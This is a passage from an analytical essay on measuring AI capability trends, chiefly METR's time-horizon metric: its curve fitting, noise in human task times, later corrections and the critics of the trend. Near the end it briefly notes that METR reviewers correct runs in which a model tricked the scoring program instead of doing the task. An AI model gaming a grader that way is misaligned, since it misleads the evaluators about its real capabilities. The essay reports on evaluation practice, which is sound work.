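Zhu's price study shows that the spacing problem can matter in practice. It estimates how fast the price of a given level of capability has fallen, which requires knowing how much better one model is than another as well as which is better. Zhu built a capability scale similar to Epoch's, with ten benchmarks linking older and newer models. On six of these, models from different periods did unexpectedly well or badly for their overall ability, a possible sign of contamination.

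Removing the six hardly changed the order of the models, with a rank correlation of 0.998. But it lowered the estimated annual fall in the log of the price by 0.40 and 0.51 under two of Zhu's three ways of handling measurement error. The study's main estimate of that fall is only 0.51, or a price drop of about 40% a year. Under the third method, the change was 0.17, with an interval that includes zero. Zhu concludes that agreement on rankings does not justify claims about the size of improvements.

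This seems to conflict with the finding by Ho and colleagues that the slope barely moves when benchmarks are missing, but they dropped benchmarks at random, while Zhu removed the suspect tests together. Random removal shows how much the slope depends on any particular selection of tests, but if many tests share a fault, most of the random selections will have it too. Zhu's scale is also more sensitive to such faults than Epoch's, because it fixes the ten linking benchmarks first and fits all the others to them.

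### Prediction error as an alternative

Researchers can avoid most of the noise by measuring pretraining loss, which is also the basis of the NanoGPT speedrun. A test text of several million tokens leaves very little sampling noise. Companies rarely publish their pretraining loss, but OpenAI released its loss trend in November 2026, and Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's trend in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Loss has fallen over time at both companies.

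As Kaplan points out, this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. Epoch AI links the acceleration of 2024 partly to heavier use of reinforcement learning, so loss curves can't confirm or rule out that acceleration. Lewis's objection also applies to loss. Loss has exact units, but nobody knows how much more a model can do when its loss falls by a given amount.

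## METR's time horizon: uncertain points and a steadier slope

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, measures them by the time a skilled person would need for the same task. This unit is more familiar than an index score or a training loss, neither of which shows what a model can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 50% of the time. A two-hour horizon refers to the person's working time, not the model's, and AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

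Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In METR's later data, the more recent doubling time was about four months. Many forecasts rely on this trend, although a single model's horizon is often uncertain by a factor of two in each direction.

### How METR produces one point

1. METR assembles tasks with automatic scoring. The set it used until autumn 2026 had 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Converting data from one format to another takes about an hour, and the longest tasks take up to 30 hours.
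2. It pays professionals to attempt the tasks against the clock and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate.
3. It runs each model several times on every task, usually six or eight, and marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
4. It fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the length of the task, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

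The curve in the last step is

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Epoch Capabilities Index, p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. In the 2025 paper, models' 80% horizons were roughly a fifth of their 50% horizons, so β is about 0.86. A model with a one-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on 12-minute tasks and 20% of the time on five-hour ones.

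Running a model more often on the same tasks removes little of the error in its estimated horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that in 83% of cases, a model's attempts at a task all had the same result. If the attempts had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. Most of the error therefore comes from the choice of tasks, and only adding more tasks would reduce it.

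### Uncertain points on a steep line

The error margins are widest for the newest models. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Its successor, Opus 4.6, was released about two and a half months later and had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The two intervals overlap so much that the horizons alone are weak evidence that the later model was better.

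The slope is more certain than the individual points because progress has been so fast. A margin of error of a factor of two each way means a standard error of about half a doubling. If twenty models were spread over four years, with independent errors of that size and a true doubling time of 4 months, the estimated doubling time would fall between about 3.8 and 4.3 months.

The real margin is wider because the errors are not independent. The estimates for two models with similar horizons depend on the same few tasks. If those tasks happen to suit AI, both horizons will be too high, and so will that part of the trend line.

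### Why the doubling time matters more than the level

Kwa and colleagues tested how measurement errors affect a forecast of when models will reach a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. For each source of noise, they randomly altered the data 10,000 times and extrapolated the trend each time. Their forecast was between late 2028 and early 2031.

An error in the level of the trend has little effect on such a forecast. If every true horizon is half the measured one, models need one more doubling, which takes seven months. Even a tenfold error adds only 3.3 doublings, or just under two years.

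An error in the doubling time matters much more, because it affects every later doubling. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the paper, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Going from there to 167 hours takes 7.6 doublings, or about 4.5 years at the original rate of one doubling every seven months. If the true doubling time were 14 months, it would take about 4.5 years longer.

Forecasts depend heavily on the slope, as the following year showed. If the time horizon had kept doubling every seven months, it would have grown from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes in February 2025 to about 2.7 hours by February 2026. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours that month, and even the bottom of its interval was nearly twice the forecast. METR had enlarged its task set in the meantime, but most of the gap came from a faster trend, a possibility the paper had raised.

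Cotra, who works at METR, had a similar experience. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, Cotra expected more than 100 hours.

### Errors that grow at the frontier

The chart has a logarithmic scale, so an error makes the line too steep only if it inflates new models' horizons by a larger factor than old models'. If the inflation grows from a factor of 1 to a factor of r over Y years, it adds log₂(r)/Y doublings a year to the measured trend.

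In March 2026, METR corrected an error of this kind. The fitting procedure included an unintended penalty on steep curves, which made every curve a little too shallow. This pushed the 50% point towards longer tasks for strong models and tended to push it towards shorter tasks for weak ones. In a note that month, METR researcher Alexander Barry reported that the correction had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

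Barry also examined other choices in the analysis and found that most reasonable alternatives lowered the newest horizons too. Strong models sometimes fail trivial tasks, which the logistic curve assumes almost never happens, and a few such failures make the fitted curve shallower. To test this, Barry changed Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its results had improved.

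The next table shows how much errors like these could matter. It starts from a measured doubling time of 4 months and assumes that each error, taken alone, grew steadily from zero over two years. The reductions come from Barry, and the last column is calculated with the formula above.

| Correction | Reduction in the newest 50% horizons | Doubling time after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the penalty on steep curves | up to 20% | up to 4.2 months |
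| Treating all tasks over 8 hours as 8-hour tasks | 10–15% | 4.1–4.2 months |
| Using a different success curve | up to 35% | up to 4.5 months |
| Allowing for noise in human times, central estimate | 30% | 4.4 months |
| Allowing for noise in human times, upper estimate | 60% | 5.1 months |

Several of these errors could be present at once, and they all shift the estimate in the same direction. But even the largest leaves the doubling time well under the seven months in the 2025 paper.

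Some choices affect one model much more than the others. About 15% of the tasks are public, so a developer could have trained on them. Leaving them out changed most horizons by only 5–10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from the five RE-Bench tasks, which are machine learning research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry suspects the drop just shows how much a few tasks can move an estimate.

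### How long the tasks really take

The human times used to measure task length are also noisy. Barry estimated that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. METR often averages several attempts, which reduces the noise, but long tasks are more likely to have only an expert estimate.

This noise probably makes the longest tasks look longer than they are, through the same winner's curse that affects models. If ten tasks each truly take eight hours and one person attempts each, noise of the size Barry found would typically make the longest recorded time about 27 hours. A model that solved that task would be credited with solving a 27-hour task, though the task really takes eight hours.

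In the middle of the range of task lengths, errors in the recorded times partly offset each other, because some tasks are shorter than recorded and others are longer. At the top, there are few longer tasks whose times could have been recorded as too short, so the errors offset each other less and mainly affect the models with the longest horizons.

Barry estimated its size by adding extra noise to the human times, measuring how much the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to a dataset with no noise. This gave the 30% reduction in the table, though Barry could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

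The human times can also err in the opposite direction, because METR averages only successful attempts and leaves out people who gave up or ran out of time. In the 2025 paper, 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. If the people who failed would have needed longer, the recorded times are too short and the models' horizons are too low.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data in late November 2026 with these problems in mind. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. For the newest models, that would roughly cancel Barry's 30% reduction. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. If the same error, as large as the typical difference between two people, affected the human times for all the tasks, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction,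 equal to almost five months of progress at the recent rate.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which is less than two weeks for a doubling time of four months. This stability is partly automatic, because making every task 2.3 times as long multiplies every horizon by 2.3 without changing the slope. But some of the variations could have changed the slope, and the effect was still small.

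METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which might bias the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the necessary data. If it happened, an average professional would need longer than the recorded time on the hard tasks but not on the easy ones. The newest models' horizons would then be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the measured one. For example, suppose the people who did the longest tasks were twice as fast as average, and the resulting understatement of horizons grew from nothing to a factor of two over two years of model releases. A measured doubling time of 4 months would then really be about 3.4 months.

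The level of the horizon depends even more on which people the models are compared with. Kwa and colleagues found that, on a small set of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A horizon measured in contractor hours is therefore a poor guide to how much of an experienced employee's day a model could take over.

### Too few tasks, too many curves

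shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, objected that METR had few tasks of the lengths that decided the leading models' horizons in 2025. A developer that did well on the subjects of those tasks could gain a long horizon, even without intending to. One commenter cited the huge interval for Opus 4.5 as proof that the data were too thin for reliable conclusions.

Another commenter replied that the logistic curve is only one of many that fit, and that others still give an exponential trend. Barry's comparisons support this, since the choice of curve changed Opus 4.6's horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and most other models' horizons by less. The worry about subjects remains, because if developers increasingly train on the kinds of programming that METR tests, every curve will show the same exaggerated rise.

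The raw results at least make it hard to dismiss the recent progress as an artefact of curve fitting. METR's data included 19 tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Cotra points out that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

Critics also question whether the growth is exponential. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to the data and found that they fit about equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR defends the exponential by citing its 2025 paper, in which an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. It also rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of a slowdown.

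METR and Moss can both be right, because METR ruled out some sharply bending curves, while Moss found others that the data cannot distinguish. Detecting a bend takes far more data than measuring an average slope, as the false alarms in the Epoch Capabilities Index showed. So the estimate of the past doubling time can be fairly reliable even though extending it several years ahead is a guess.

METR also notes that the 50% and 80% horizons have risen at similar rates. This supports the trend less than two independent measurements would, because both horizons come from the same curve and the same attempts. The curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit the top and bottom of the success range separately, as METR (2026) explained in a January note on the method's limits. If all models had the same β, their 80% horizons would be a fixed fraction of their 50% horizons, and the two doubling times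 would be identical whatever the data. Barry found that other reasonable curves could double the 80% horizons of recent models.

### Not every tenfold increase is equal

Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, questioned a more basic assumption. METR's curve treats each doubling of human time as making a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced this straight-line relationship with a spline, a flexible curve whose shape comes from the data, and fitted it to 228 tasks and 26 models:

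log(p/(1 − p)) = α − βf(log₂ t)

Here α is the model's ability, and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. In METR's version, f is a straight line.

The fitted f was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For AI, a 20-minute task in METR's set is barely harder than a 3-minute one. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart.

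To check that the spline was not just following noise, they fitted it to some of the tasks and used it to predict results on the rest. It predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures, though for most individual models the difference was too uncertain to establish. The improvement came mainly from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, many from the GPT-4 period. Some of these models' new horizons fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. The strongest models' horizons hardly changed.

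Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted each model's rescaled ability α instead of its horizon, the result was almost identical to METR's chart (R² = 0.996). METR's numbers may therefore track ability on these tasks better than they track hours. This supports the trend as a measure of progress but weakens the claim that the chart is in natural units. Lewis's complaint that no measure of AI has steps of equal size applies here too, since even a scale in hours has a stretch where the steps are easier.

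METR also found exponential growth in several other fields, though the time horizons differed widely. Kwa and colleagues found an exponential trend on SWE-bench Verified too, with an even shorter doubling time. One of the chart's critics replied in Transformer, a publication about AI, that these comparisons share many of the chart's weaknesses, since many of the human times are guesses, the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and AI companies train heavily for all of them. If so, the agreement between these trends adds little evidence, as with the metric learning papers that copied one another's baseline scores.

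A better check in the 2025 paper compared more and less "messy" tasks, where messiness included features such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on both groups. This suggests that using tidy tasks raised the level of the trend more than its slope, at least up to early 2025 and for tasks that a computer could mark.

### The trend in November 2026

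By spring 2026, the task set was almost too easy to measure the best models. The last addition to the old chart, in May, was an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

On 20 November METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It covers only public models, so the trend leaves out any stronger systems companies use internally. METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities have kept growing exponentially. The earlier chart had shown the time horizon doubling every four months.

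The models were weaker at work that called for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The exponential trend therefore describes tasks with a clear right answer, which are also the easiest to use for training.

Longer tasks ease the shortage at the top of the range, but they bring back the problem of measuring how long humans take. Few people can be paid to spend weeks on a test, so METR must rely more on estimates, which Barry found to be noisier than timed attempts. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty may not keep rising steadily with human time beyond the old limit of about 30 hours. If difficulty levels off, horizons could rise sharply with little real improvement, as they probably did between 2 and 30 minutes.

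Cotra doubts that the unit will still be meaningful at that length. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide among several people, but a project of several months usually consists of smaller jobs. An agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks and keep good records might make progress on projects of almost any length. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task. For large software projects, it is much less clear whether the work is one long task or many short ones.

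### Selection when the tester is independent

METR runs the tests itself, which rules out the most direct kinds of selective reporting. A company can't submit its best run out of ten, because METR decides how many runs to make and uses them all to calculate the success rate. The company also can't withhold a disappointing result for a model it has released, because METR's policy is to publish once the model is public and METR has an estimate it "can stand behind". Reviewers also check for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program instead of doing the task, and correct the scores.

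METR also uses a small set of practice tasks to choose the software that gives a model its tools and to fix any false failures before it runs the main set, which protects against test-set reuse. However, newer models can use newer software, such as the coding tools Claude Code and Codex. If these tools help, some of the measured rise comes from better tools rather than better models.

METR still chooses which models to test. It has limited staff and does not promise complete coverage. In mid-2026, the models without a published horizon included GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Claude Opus 4.7. METR prioritizes tests that help it assess the risks of autonomous AI, and sometimes runs tests out of curiosity. These gaps make the trend less precise, but they would bias it only if METR's reasons for skipping a model were related to how well the model would have scored.

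The chart shows only record-setting models, which favours lucky estimates. This has a more predictable effect, making progress look faster, because the estimates have become noisier over time. A margin of a factor of two implies a standard error of about 0.5 doublings, but the interval for Opus 4.6 implies about 0.9. If each record is the better of two equally good models, luck adds about 0.3 doublings at the lower noise level and 0.5 at the higher one. Over two years, that difference would make a true doubling time of 4 months look like about 3.85 months.

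Companies can still influence the trend through what they train their models to do. They know what kinds of tasks METR uses, and they have commercial reasons to improve their models at programming whether or not METR tests it. Independent testing can't remove this effect, because the models actually get better at those tasks. The trend is therefore a reasonable measure of progress in software work, but a less reliable one for work that companies train their models on less.
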